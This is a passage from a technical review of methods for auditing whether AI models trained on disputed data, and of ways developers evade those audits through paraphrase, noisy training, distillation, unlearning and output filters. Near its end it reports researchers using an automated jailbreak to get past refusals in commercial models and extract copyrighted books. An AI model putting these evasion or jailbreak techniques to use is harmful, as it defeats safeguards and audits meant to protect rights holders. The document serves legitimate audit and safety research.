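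Luck could also account for part of the restored scores, because Li and colleagues chose each rewrite on the same 200 texts that they used for the final score, and they describe no separate set for testing. With 100 used and 100 unused texts, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, so the best of 20 independent rewrites would on average score almost 0.08 too high. The gains of 0.13 on Wikipedia are larger than that, but the gain of 0.085 on Hacker News is close to it.

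A control experiment used a model that had trained on neither the texts nor any rewritten version of them. After the search, the AUC for four tests on two sources lay between 0.44 and 0.50, so the search had produced no false evidence of training. This is reassuring but slightly odd, because a search that keeps the best of several rewrites should end a little above 0.5 when it is scored on the texts that guided it, and all eight results fell below that. Eight results on one model also can't establish how often the method would lead to a false accusation.

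The auditor can fix this by choosing the rewrite on half of the texts and testing it once on the other half. A rewrite that scored best by chance on the first half has no advantage on the second, so the false positive rate returns to that of the underlying test. The drawback is a smaller sample.

Splitting the texts doesn't help if the comparison texts are unsuitable. If they are newer than the disputed texts, for instance, the search may find a rewrite that emphasizes the difference in date, which will also appear in the fresh half. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly dividing a single pool of texts, which a publisher can't do after the model has been trained.

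### Reworded test questions

Developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A score means little if the model trained on the questions, so publishing one amounts to an exclusion claim. Developers usually support this claim by searching their training data for fragments of the test. They searched for runs of 13 words or tokens for GPT-3, 50 characters for GPT-4, and eight tokens for Llama 3. Searching the data doesn't rely on weak signals, as membership inference does, but the result depends on what counts as a match.

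Shilov and colleagues point out that the 13-word check can miss near-duplicates such as reworded questions, which may inflate scores. By their exchange rate between altered and exact copies, a model would memorize a question from five to eight copies with half of the tokens changed about as well as from one exact copy.

A developer could also exploit the gap deliberately. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on altered versions of recent texts that shared no run of text with the originals long enough to count as a match. Many of the models could then reproduce the originals almost word for word, and larger models generally did this more easily. A developer who trained on such versions of a benchmark could truthfully report no overlap. The texts were a news article, a social media post and a company blog post rather than test questions, so the experiment does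 not measure how much an altered copy of a benchmark would raise a score. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers report other measures of similarity alongside shared runs of text.

Translations would be harder still to catch, because a translated question may share no words with the original. If Kazdan and colleagues are right that translations affect models more like exact copies as the models become more capable, searches for matching words will miss more of the text that has this effect. Some developers already use another model to measure how close documents are in meaning, and remove those too close to one they have kept. The same technique could check training data against a benchmark, but someone would have to set the threshold, since an ordinary textbook page on the same subject may also resemble a test question.

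## Experiments on noisy training and distillation

Besides paraphrasing the data, a developer can change the training procedure by adding noise to the updates or by distilling the released model from another one. Shao and colleagues included noisy training in DATABench, which tests nine audits against 17 methods of evasion and five of false attribution. Most of their tests used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes.

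### Nine audits of small image models

Four of the audits rely on signals already in the data. A model has to learn from the pictures to be useful, so a developer can't remove these signals, only weaken the link between the model and particular pictures. The other five audits look for planted marks, such as a faint pattern that makes a trained model misclassify any picture carrying it. A model can be useful without learning the mark, so the developer can try to remove it from the data, keep the model from learning it, or refuse queries that seem to contain it.

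The first of the four inherent-signal audits is Shokri and colleagues' membership test. Rapid is a newer membership test that corrects for each picture's difficulty. Dataset inference checks whether the model classifies the disputed pictures with an unusually wide margin. In data-use auditing, the owner makes two slightly different versions of each picture, publishes one, and later checks whether the model shows more signs of having been trained on the published versions than on the unpublished ones. The result is the share of the pictures that the audit needs to reach a verdict, and 100% means that it found no use.

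Shao and colleagues treat a membership score above 0.5, or a p-value below 0.05, as a sign that the data was used. The table shows how the four audits performed against some of the evasions.

| Training | Accuracy | Shokri score | Rapid score | Dataset inference, p | Data-use audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 10⁻²⁵ | 17% |
| Pictures cleaned by a neural network | 85.9% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 60% |
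| Synthetic pictures | 78.0% | 0.47 | 0.71 | 10⁻³ | 100% |
| Noise, ε = 64 | 70.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 10⁻³ | 100% |
| Noise, ε = 32 | 68.5% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 100% |

For the synthetic pictures, the developer trains an image generator on the disputed data and then trains the classifier only on the generator's images. This took about 65 times as long as ordinary training. The method defeated two of the four audits, but dataset inference still detected that the data had been used, and the Rapid score went up.

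For a dataset that the model had never used, Rapid gave a score of 0.22, but the Shokri test gave 0.54 and dataset inference gave p = 0.01, so the latter two would have falsely indicated that the developer had used it. The fall in the Shokri score from 0.62 to 0.47 is therefore weak evidence. Rapid separates used from unused data much better, which makes its 0.71 more informative. However, the benchmark has no control model trained on synthetic pictures made without the disputed data, so the 0.71 could also be an artefact of synthetic training.

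Noise at ε = 32 hid the data from all four audits, though only barely from dataset inference. The differential privacy bound doesn't explain this result, because at this setting it allows a TPR of up to 80 trillion times the FPR. A better test might therefore still find the data. Two of the planted marks, which both work by changing the labels on some pictures, survived the noise. The marked models still gave the expected response to 100% and 84% of the test pictures.

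### The ten-point rule

Because the model has to stay useful, Shao and colleagues count an evasion as failed if accuracy drops by more than 10 points. Synthetic pictures lower accuracy by 9.55 points and just pass, while noise at ε = 32 lowers it by 19 points and fails. Both would fail with a limit of five points and pass with a limit of 20.

Allowing accuracy to fall by 10 points is generous. The synthetic pictures raised the share of wrong answers from 12% to 22%, and few companies would release a model that makes nearly twice as many mistakes as necessary. Shao and colleagues also apply the rule unevenly, since they credit one simple image filter with evading seven audits although accuracy fell by more than 10 points in all seven cases.

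The evasions that reduce accuracy only slightly are more worrying. Cleaning the pictures with a neural network before training defeated five of the nine audits, including four of the five marks, and lowered accuracy by two to three points. Transforming incoming pictures at serving time defeated eight audits, six of them with an accuracy loss of about three points or less. An auditor with the model's weights could bypass the transformation at serving time, but not the cleaning before training.

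Tuning might also reduce the 19-point loss in accuracy. Shao and colleagues used standard settings throughout and note that tuning can often recover accuracy, though possibly with less concealment. Starting from a network already trained on other pictures helped only a little, since noise at ε = 64 still lowered accuracy by 15 points.

DATABench concludes that the audits are just as vulnerable on modern models and larger datasets, but its results are mixed. It repeated some tests with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on 100 classes from the ImageNet collection. Two of the marks failed there without any evasion. Cleaning the pictures, which had defeated five audits on CIFAR-10, defeated none of the seven that still worked. Transforming the inputs at serving time defeated six of the seven and lowered accuracy by five to seven points. DATABench did not try noisy training or synthetic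 data on this model, and it left out generative models because audits of those are unreliable even when nobody interferes. It therefore shows that an informed developer can beat many audits of small image classifiers, but it doesn't show how far noise would degrade a large language model.

### What a distilled model keeps

A developer can use distillation to evade an audit by privately training a teacher model on the disputed text, training a student model on the teacher's outputs, and releasing only the student. Any trace of the original wording then has to pass through the teacher's outputs. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* that a distilled image classifier escaped all eleven verification methods they tested.

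In language models, distillation hides much of the training text that a teacher can reproduce. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and the other, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of every passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher did so for 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary model for 0.17% and the student for 0.07%. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary model.

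The teacher could recite 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model could not, and the student could recite only 18 of them. A second student, trained on text that the teacher wrote after seeing the opening of each passage, could recite 50. Most of what the students could recite was highly predictable text that the ordinary model had also memorised, so it is poor evidence for a publisher trying to show that its text was used in training.

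Borkar's student models trained on the disputed passages, or at least on their openings. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested the more worrying case, in which the student trains on none of the disputed data. They split 11,000 instructions and answers in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled them into students using only the other half. Membership tests on the students could still identify items the teacher had trained on, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the distillation method. Most tests on the teachers scored between 0.88 and 0.98.

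The students could also recite 11% of the items that their teachers had memorised, compared with about 21% for Borkar's first student. Keeping the original text away from the student therefore seems to help the developer, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. All the models in the second experiment were small by current standards and fine-tuned on little data, which makes traces easier to find. The test that reached 0.83 also compares the student with the teacher before fine-tuning, and an outsider may not know which model that was.

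Other experiments also find that part of the signal gets through. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) inserted unusual test passages into a model's training data and looked for traces of them in text the model wrote afterwards. That text revealed which passages had been in the training data better than chance, but much less reliably than testing the model itself. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) extracts more signal from such text by training a second model on it and testing that model for the original passages. Influences too faint to detect in any one synthetic document can add up in the second model's weights. The second model is in effect a distilled student, and the paper reports that strong membership inference remains possible. Its test passages were deliberately odd, though, and an ordinary news article would leave a weaker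 trace.

Distillation does not always protect the items used, either. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) found that membership tests were about equally accurate on teachers and students overall, but that items that had been used were easier to detect in the students. *Leaky Students* (2026) found membership signals even when the student learned from the teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts and reference answers guided that feedback.

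### Identifying the teacher

An auditor might instead try to show that a model is somebody's student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure the loss on them under the suspected student and under an earlier version of the same model. The score for a candidate teacher is

score = (loss under the earlier version) − (loss under the student),

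averaged over its answers. If one teacher's answers have a loss of 1.2 under the earlier version and 0.9 under the student, that teacher scores 0.3. As in the ratio test, the comparison corrects for how predictable the text is.

Rawat and colleagues' method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students they trained, and from ten candidates for seven publicly released models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one set of trials, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But the method never identified DeepSeek-R1 when they scored the released models using only its final answers, without its written reasoning. This is a serious limitation because many companies hide their commercial models' reasoning.

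Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than choosing among them. The method detected distillation in all 12 students of two reasoning models but in only one of seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning. Rawat and colleagues then removed the true teacher from the list and set the threshold without using any of its students, which is the situation an auditor would face if the developer had kept its teacher private. In this test, the method wrongly named another teacher for five of the 19 students.

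*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) calibrates the error rate by training both distilled and independent models for comparison. It reports a true positive rate of 100% at a significance level of 0.02, but only for one teacher, and the method requires that teacher's reasoning. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) doesn't require the teacher's weights, but the auditor still has to name a possible teacher. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) uses only the student's answers, which contain more tokens predicted with near certainty when the question was used in distillation. This can reveal which questions the developer put to the teacher, but not which books the teacher had trained on.

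The owner of a teacher can also mark its outputs. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged 79–81% of texts by students of a watermarked teacher and about 1.4% of texts by students of an unmarked one. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) chooses the teacher's words so that the mark is easy to detect in a student, with little loss of quality. A student can pick up a mark from very little data. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) identified a student when only 5% of its 1,000 distillation examples came from the subject area that carried the mark.

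These methods mostly protect AI companies against rivals who copy their models. They do little for a publisher whose books were used to train a private teacher model, because the developer has no reason to mark the teacher or let anyone query it. The publisher can test the student model for traces of the books, or ask a court to order the developer to disclose the teacher and its training records.

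### Manufactured accusations

An accuser can also cheat by altering a dataset so that audits falsely report that a model trained on it. Shao and colleagues tested this by making small changes to a dataset's pictures. With access to the model's weights, four of their five methods raised the Rapid score from 0.22 to between 0.79 and 0.89. Without the weights, no method raised it above 0.28. Most of the tests for planted marks were easy to fool with or without the weights. One such test, which examines the model's behavior near its decision boundaries instead of counting expected answers, gave a false positive in only one of ten attempts.

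Data-use auditing, which had resisted the serving-time evasion best, was among the easiest to forge. Normally, it checked all of the unused pictures and found no evidence that the model had used them. After the changes, it checked less than 2% of them before falsely reporting that the model had used them, even when the forger had no access to the weights.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied such forgeries more closely in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*. They altered unused pictures by at most four brightness levels out of 255 to make the model more confident of the correct label. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a forged picture looked more like training data than a real training picture did about 95% of the time. LiRA, a test that relies on many comparison models, was less affected. Its AUC for recognising real training pictures fell from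 0.72 to 0.65 when the unused pictures were forged.

As with forged camera traces, the forgeries were too good, in that the model's confidence in them changed unusually little when the pixels changed slightly. A detector based on this told forged from real training pictures with an AUC of 0.91 with full access to the model, and about 0.82 with only its confidence scores. A forger who tried hard to hide the sign lowered the full-access AUC to 0.59, but the forged pictures then had almost no effect on LiRA. Gao and colleagues tested only images, and point out that an imperceptible change is much harder to define for text.

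In the experiments, noisy training and distillation also made forgery easier. Both weaken the signal from real training pictures, so the signal from forged ones is stronger by comparison. With either technique or a third one, LiRA's AUC for telling real training pictures from forged ones fell from 0.65 to between 0.55 and 0.60. A developer that uses one of them to hide its data also makes audits of its model easier to fake.

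Forged accusations help a guilty developer because they make honest accusations weaker evidence. Suppose an audit flags 80% of developers who used the data and 1% of those who didn't. A flag is then 80 times as likely if the developer is guilty. But if one in ten accusers without a real case can forge a flag at will, innocent developers get flagged about 11% of the time, and a flag is only about seven times as likely if the developer is guilty. A developer can therefore cast doubt on an accusation by showing that cheating is possible and hard to rule out, without showing that its accuser cheated.

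The developer is also well placed to produce the forgeries because it has the model's weights. Someone accusing the maker of a closed model doesn't have them, and pictures forged without the weights barely moved either membership score in DATABench. The developer could forge items that it plainly never used, run the accuser's test on them in court and show that the test flags them. Gao and colleagues suggest that an organisation might even release forged items to confuse anyone auditing its model.

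A court can guard against both kinds of forgery by checking when each item was last changed. These forgers study the finished model to work out their changes, so a forged item can't be older than the model. If the data owner published a commitment to the original files before the developer began training, and the auditor tests only those files, the owner can't have fitted them to the model. For data-use auditing, the commitment has to cover both versions of every picture. The same requirement would reveal whether a developer's courtroom demonstration used items altered after training.

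## Experiments on unlearning before an audit

A developer has to deduplicate, paraphrase or add noise before or during training, but can apply unlearning to a finished model, even after a publisher has complained. Unlearning takes only a short extra round of training, while retraining a large model without the disputed books would be slow and expensive.

### How unlearning changes a model

Most methods try to do two things at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the usual objective as

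total loss = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The first term penalises the model for retaining the unwanted text, the second penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and α sets the balance between them.

The methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text. On one benchmark, this made the model lose nearly all of its usefulness without the second term, and 18% with it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and makes it less likely. Other methods train the model on substitutes, such as a wrong date for an event or the continuation that a model unfamiliar with Harry Potter would probably give. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), but only for text on the unwanted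 topic.

True removal means something stricter. The goal is the model that the developer would have had after training on everything except the unwanted data, and the sure way to get it is to retrain without that data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition for a single fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning should look no different. In symbols,

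I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original set of weights, U(θ) is the set after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still reveal the answer, the developer has only suppressed it. Suppression may be enough to defeat a test of the model's loss or answers, but it leaves something for an auditor with the weights to find.

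### Bringing the text back by retraining

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a Llama-2 model until it had memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then used unlearning to suppress the excerpt. They then briefly retrained the model on general facts about three of the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. After this retraining, the model's continuations on 15 test passages were much closer to Rowling's wording, and some reproduced it verbatim.

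In a second experiment, the researchers suppressed the model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels more broadly, then retrained it only on sentences that didn't mention Hermione Granger. Her name came back in more than 70% of tests when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been heavier.

A toy experiment with lists of first names suggests why this works. Unlearning lowered the probability of each name but left the associations between names in place, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark", which had often followed it. When the pair had occurred seven times in the training text, the most heavily retrained model produced it in every test. The model produced it in 23% of tests when the pair had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once. A publisher whose article appeared once in a huge training set should therefore expect much less from this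 method than the owner of a much-quoted novel.

How often retraining revives the pair also depends on the text used. In the same toy setting, English text ending in "Anthony" revived it in every test, a list of women's names did so in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

Retraining can mislead an auditor if it teaches the model the missing material again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and applied unlearning to all of them in Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. For facts learned in pretraining, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, with all three unlearning methods they tested.

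The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing among four answers scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing.

Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were harder to recover after two of the three unlearning methods, with retraining restoring less than 35% of the model's accuracy on invented people's birthdays. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining, so there was little left to recover. Many unlearning experiments use fine-tuned material because it is easy to control. Deeb and Roger warn that these experiments may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for pretraining data.

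For a copyright audit, recovered facts are weaker evidence than recovered wording, for the same reason that a summary of a book is.

### Bringing it back by lowering precision

Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a practice called quantization. Zhang and colleagues found that this can undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve usefulness retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. In one test on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Quantization to 8 bits did not have this effect.

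Quantization rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 1 and that unlearning moves another weight from 0.300 to 0.303. At 4 bits the step is 0.125, and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is about 0.008, and the two values round to different multiples. Developers keep the changes small to protect the rest of the model. In the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues cite, unlearning used learning rates (the size of each adjustment) at least 30 times smaller than the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

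Quantization has an advantage over retraining as evidence because rounding can't add information about a passage, so if the passage reappears, the information was already in the weights. An auditor still needs a comparison, since rounding shifts a model's behaviour in general. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, counts a rise in correct answers as recovery only if matched control questions don't show a similar change. Failure to recover anything is weaker evidence. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that verbatim recall scores fell in many models after quantization, presumably because coarse rounding also damages recall.

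### Newer methods against the same tests

The 2024 experiments tested methods common at the time. Developers of unlearning methods now routinely test against both retraining and quantization, and some of the results are much better.

*RepSelect* (2026) reports the strongest resistance to recovery of suppressed answers. On Llama 3.1 8B and a set of biology questions, neither quantization nor retraining on harmless text raised the probability of those answers by more than 0.1 points. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept memorisation of news articles and books low after 4-bit quantization, on the benchmark where Zhang and colleagues had seen memorisation return. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), earlier methods mostly changed the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores. The paper's method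 also changes weaker patterns, and those changes largely persist.

Other recent methods only partly withstand the tests. *TULIP* (2026) holds up at 8-bit precision but weakens at 4-bit, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also finds more residual memorisation at 4-bit than at 8-bit. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), attacks that changed the weights often restored accuracy to nearly its original level.

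An unlearned model can also appear to resist retraining because unlearning damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two RMU versions that were otherwise mostly intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern across six methods, which tended to be either reversible or destructive.

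*RepSelect* suggests that this is not always true, since its advantage held at every level of side effects tested. However, its inventors chose the tests, and the history of image forensics gives little reason to assume that a method that survives today's attacks will survive later ones. A developer using one of the newer methods could probably defeat the specific tests of 2024. An auditor who retrains a model and recovers nothing therefore can't conclude that the developer never used the text.

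An outside auditor of a commercial model also lacks a version of that model trained without the disputed text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining worked best when it mixed the disputed text with other text, while indirect material such as paraphrases recovered little. But retraining on the disputed text can teach a model the text for the first time. The researchers could allow for this by giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen the text.

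### Detecting that unlearning took place

An auditor can look for signs of unlearning instead of trying to recover the text. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell original models from unlearned ones. It was over 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the suppressed topic. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

How well the classifier detects unlearning depends on the unlearning method and on what the auditor can see. Paper Notes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports results for two methods, NPO and RMU. NPO degraded Zephyr-7B, a small open model, enough that the classifier detected the unlearning from the model's text in 99–100% of cases. RMU is subtler. From text alone, on unrelated questions, the classifier was right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B, barely better than chance, and 96% for the larger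 Yi-34B. With access to activations, its accuracy generally exceeded 90%.

The classifier has to learn from examples of models before and after unlearning. An auditor rarely has the "before" version of a commercial model, so they would have to train the classifier on other models and hope that it transfers. The classifier transferred reasonably well between some models but poorly from Llama 3.1 8B to others.

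Flags from a classifier with 90% accuracy are also less reliable when few models have undergone unlearning. Suppose one model in ten has undergone it, and the classifier is right 90% of the time both on those models and on the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag another 90, so only half of its flags would be right.

A publisher will want to know what the developer suppressed, not just that it suppressed something. A Stanford group studied this in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025). They made 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2 7B, most with a single question and answer suppressed, and tried to pick out the suppressed question from a list of candidates.

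With access to the model's weights, auditors picked the right candidate 99% of the time from a list of five and 98% from a list of a thousand. Without a list, they searched 2,878 questions by topic and found the right one in 90% of cases. With only the model's text or token probabilities, they picked correctly from five candidates about 23% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

The successful test uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the weights would change if the model trained on a given question. Unlearning raises the loss on one item but not on neighbouring items, so the loss rises steeply around that item and the gradient there is large. The loss alone does not reliably identify unlearned items because some questions were already harder than others. Comparing the loss before and after unlearning corrects for this and raised the success rate from 20% to 49%, but it requires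 the original model.

The 99% figure was obtained under conditions that favour the auditor. *FUMA*, an earlier version of the study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, reports that the unlearning changed only a small set of added weights, and that the best test compared gradients in those weights with gradients in the rest. A test based on the size of the gradient over the whole model was right only 41% of the time. If a developer released a single merged set of weights, the auditor's accuracy would presumably be closer to 41%.

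The study also assumes that the model has undergone unlearning and that exactly one candidate question was the target. Because the test ranks the candidates, it will put one first even for a model that has never undergone unlearning. Without trials on such models, the rate of false accusations is unknown.

These results partly support the prediction that concealment leaves its own traces. More unlearning made the traces clearer, with suppressing 20 questions on a topic giving a much stronger signal than suppressing one. Similarly, the noise used to hide JPEG compression left pictures grainier than natural ones. The evidence is also weak in a similar way, because Chen and colleagues tested two known methods and the Stanford group used one for nearly all its trials. Detectors could do much worse against an unpublished method.

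### Passing a check on deletion

Someone who has asked a developer to delete their data may want to check that the developer did. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of such checks, assumes the developer is dishonest and controls the training data, the logs and the final model.

*Really Unlearned?* (2024) points out that a developer who knows which items a customer will check can adjust the model to give the expected answers without removing anything. The test items are hard to keep secret because a deletion request has to name the data to delete.

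Two kinds of check go further than examining the model's ordinary answers, and are stronger. In one, the data owner plants mislabelled items before training, asks the developer to delete them, and tests whether the model still gives the planted labels. In the other, the developer supplies a record of its retraining for a checker to replay. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer with full control of training can pass both checks without honestly following the deletion procedure.

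The measurements make this less alarming than it sounds. On CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures, the original model scored 100 on the supposedly deleted items and an honestly retrained one scored 83.6. The dishonest versions built to pass both checks scored 82.4 and 83.8, so by this measure they kept almost none of the benefit of the deleted items. On handwritten digits, one of them kept part of the benefit, scoring 98.2, compared with 96.4 for honest retraining and 99.5 for the original. A less demanding form of cheating kept nearly all the benefit, but it passed only replay checks that tolerate small errors, and the planted items exposed it.

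In these small image models, the developer usually couldn't pass the strict checks without losing what the model had learned. The experiments don't establish whether the same holds for language models. Like the earlier work on forged training records, though, they do undermine the checks as proof that a developer followed the agreed procedure.

### What each test requires

| Test | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
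|---|---|---|
| Reworded or indirect questions | Answers | An idea of what the developer suppressed |
| Classifier on the model's text | Answers | Similar models before and after unlearning |
| Classifier on activations | Activations, usually through the weights | Similar models before and after unlearning |
| Brief retraining | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Related text without the answers, and a control model |
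| Quantization | Weights | Control questions |
| Gradient comparison | Weights | A list or topic to search |
| Replay of the deletion | Training record | Proof that the record belongs to the released model |

An auditor without the weights has to rely mostly on asking the right question. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried many rewordings of questions on models treated with eight unlearning methods. For one method, one kind of rewording raised accuracy from around 30% to 57%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. No rewording had a comparable effect with the other seven methods, although four of those had also made the model worse in general. The researchers learned little from token probabilities that they hadn't already learned from the answers.

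RMU was among the methods that withstood rewording, and Jang and colleagues describe its removal of knowledge as robust. However, Deeb and Roger largely reversed it, along with other methods, by retraining. An auditor who could only ask questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though an auditor with the weights could have recovered most of it.

Indirect questions sometimes reveal knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) reports that models that had passed the usual evaluations still leaked distinctive details of the novels when questioned indirectly.

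A fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model on their own text, falls between the two levels of access. Hu and colleagues note that it would let an auditor retrain the model without access to the weights. But the developer runs the service and could refuse the auditor's text or route the job to another model. A company might also weaken its concealment by serving a quantized version of the model to save money. An ordinary customer could then see text that the full-precision model does not output.

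Older versions of a model can also help an auditor. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* finds that even retraining from scratch, the strictest form of removal, can expose the deleted data to someone who has token probabilities from both the old model and the new one. A publisher who suspects that a model was trained on its work therefore has good reason to record the model's responses before complaining to the developer.

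### What a trace of unlearning proves

Privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to have their personal data deleted, and developers also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge. RMU, one of the two methods in Chen and colleagues' detection experiments, was designed to remove such knowledge. Evidence that a model has undergone unlearning is therefore very weak evidence that its developer is hiding something.

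Even a trace of unlearning that points to one document doesn't establish that the developer trained on it. Suppose a woman named in a newspaper article asks a developer to delete her personal data, and the developer suppresses the facts about her. The newspaper later audits the model and finds signs of unlearning around its article. The developer may have trained on the article, or the model may have learned the same facts from a rival paper that had licensed its archive to the developer. A developer might also suppress a novel it never trained on, as a precaution, because the model had learned passages from reviews.

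The timing and scope of unlearning can help show why the developer did it, as with deduplication or paraphrasing, and a deletion request should leave paperwork. But the publisher still has to prove that the developer used its text. A trace of unlearning is more useful for deciding where to look. If an auditor then recovers long, distinctive passages by quantizing the model, or by retraining it on text that doesn't contain them, those passages are evidence that their wording was in the training data, whatever the developer's reason for suppressing it.

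## Observations of deployed models behind output filters

When an outside auditor queries a commercial model through its public service, two measures can hide memorised text. The developer may have trained the model to refuse requests for long passages of copyrighted books, and an output filter may check each answer before the auditor sees it.

### How an output filter works

An output filter compares the model's answer with an index that typically lists every run of *n* consecutive words or tokens in the protected works. Some filters check the finished answer and withhold it if too much of it matches. Others check each word as the model produces it, and make the model use a different word if that one would complete a listed run.

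Suppose a protected novel contains the sentence "The lamp on the harbour wall went out before the last boat came home", and the filter blocks any run of six matching words. The model can write "The lamp on the harbour", but "wall" would be the sixth matching word, so it writes "pier". After "went out before the last", "boat" would again be the sixth, so it writes "ferry". The customer reads "The lamp on the harbour pier went out before the last ferry came home." Twelve of the 14 words are the novelist's, in the original order, but no matching run is longer than five words.

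Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter of this kind and showed early on, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, that blocking verbatim output does not remove memorisation. They indexed the repeated ten-token runs in the 800-gigabyte Pile using a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed run but occasionally reports one that isn't there. The index took up only 1.6 gigabytes. The filter stopped every listed run, yet some answers were still so close to the originals that a reader would take them for copies. Exact matching also undercounts memorisation when there is no filter. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the number of passages counted as memorised.

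Researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a commercial product that suggests computer code. Its optional filter blocked suggestions that overlapped with public code by about 150 characters. Memorised code got past the filter when a request was written in a slightly different style. Sometimes it got past even when the request was unchanged, because Copilot altered the capitals or spacing or made small mistakes.

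A filter also protects only the works in its index, though checking the index takes almost no effort, as *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) notes. A developer could add a publisher's books to the index on the day the publisher complains, which is another reason to record the model's answers beforehand.

### Books extracted from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract text from 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorised most of the 13, so the results probably overstate what a typical author would find.

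The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the text, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or until they had made a fixed number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers used an automated method to get around their refusals.

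They then measured

recall = (words in long matching passages) / (words in the book).

A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words in the book's order, with small gaps allowed. The table gives recall for six of the books.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
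| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
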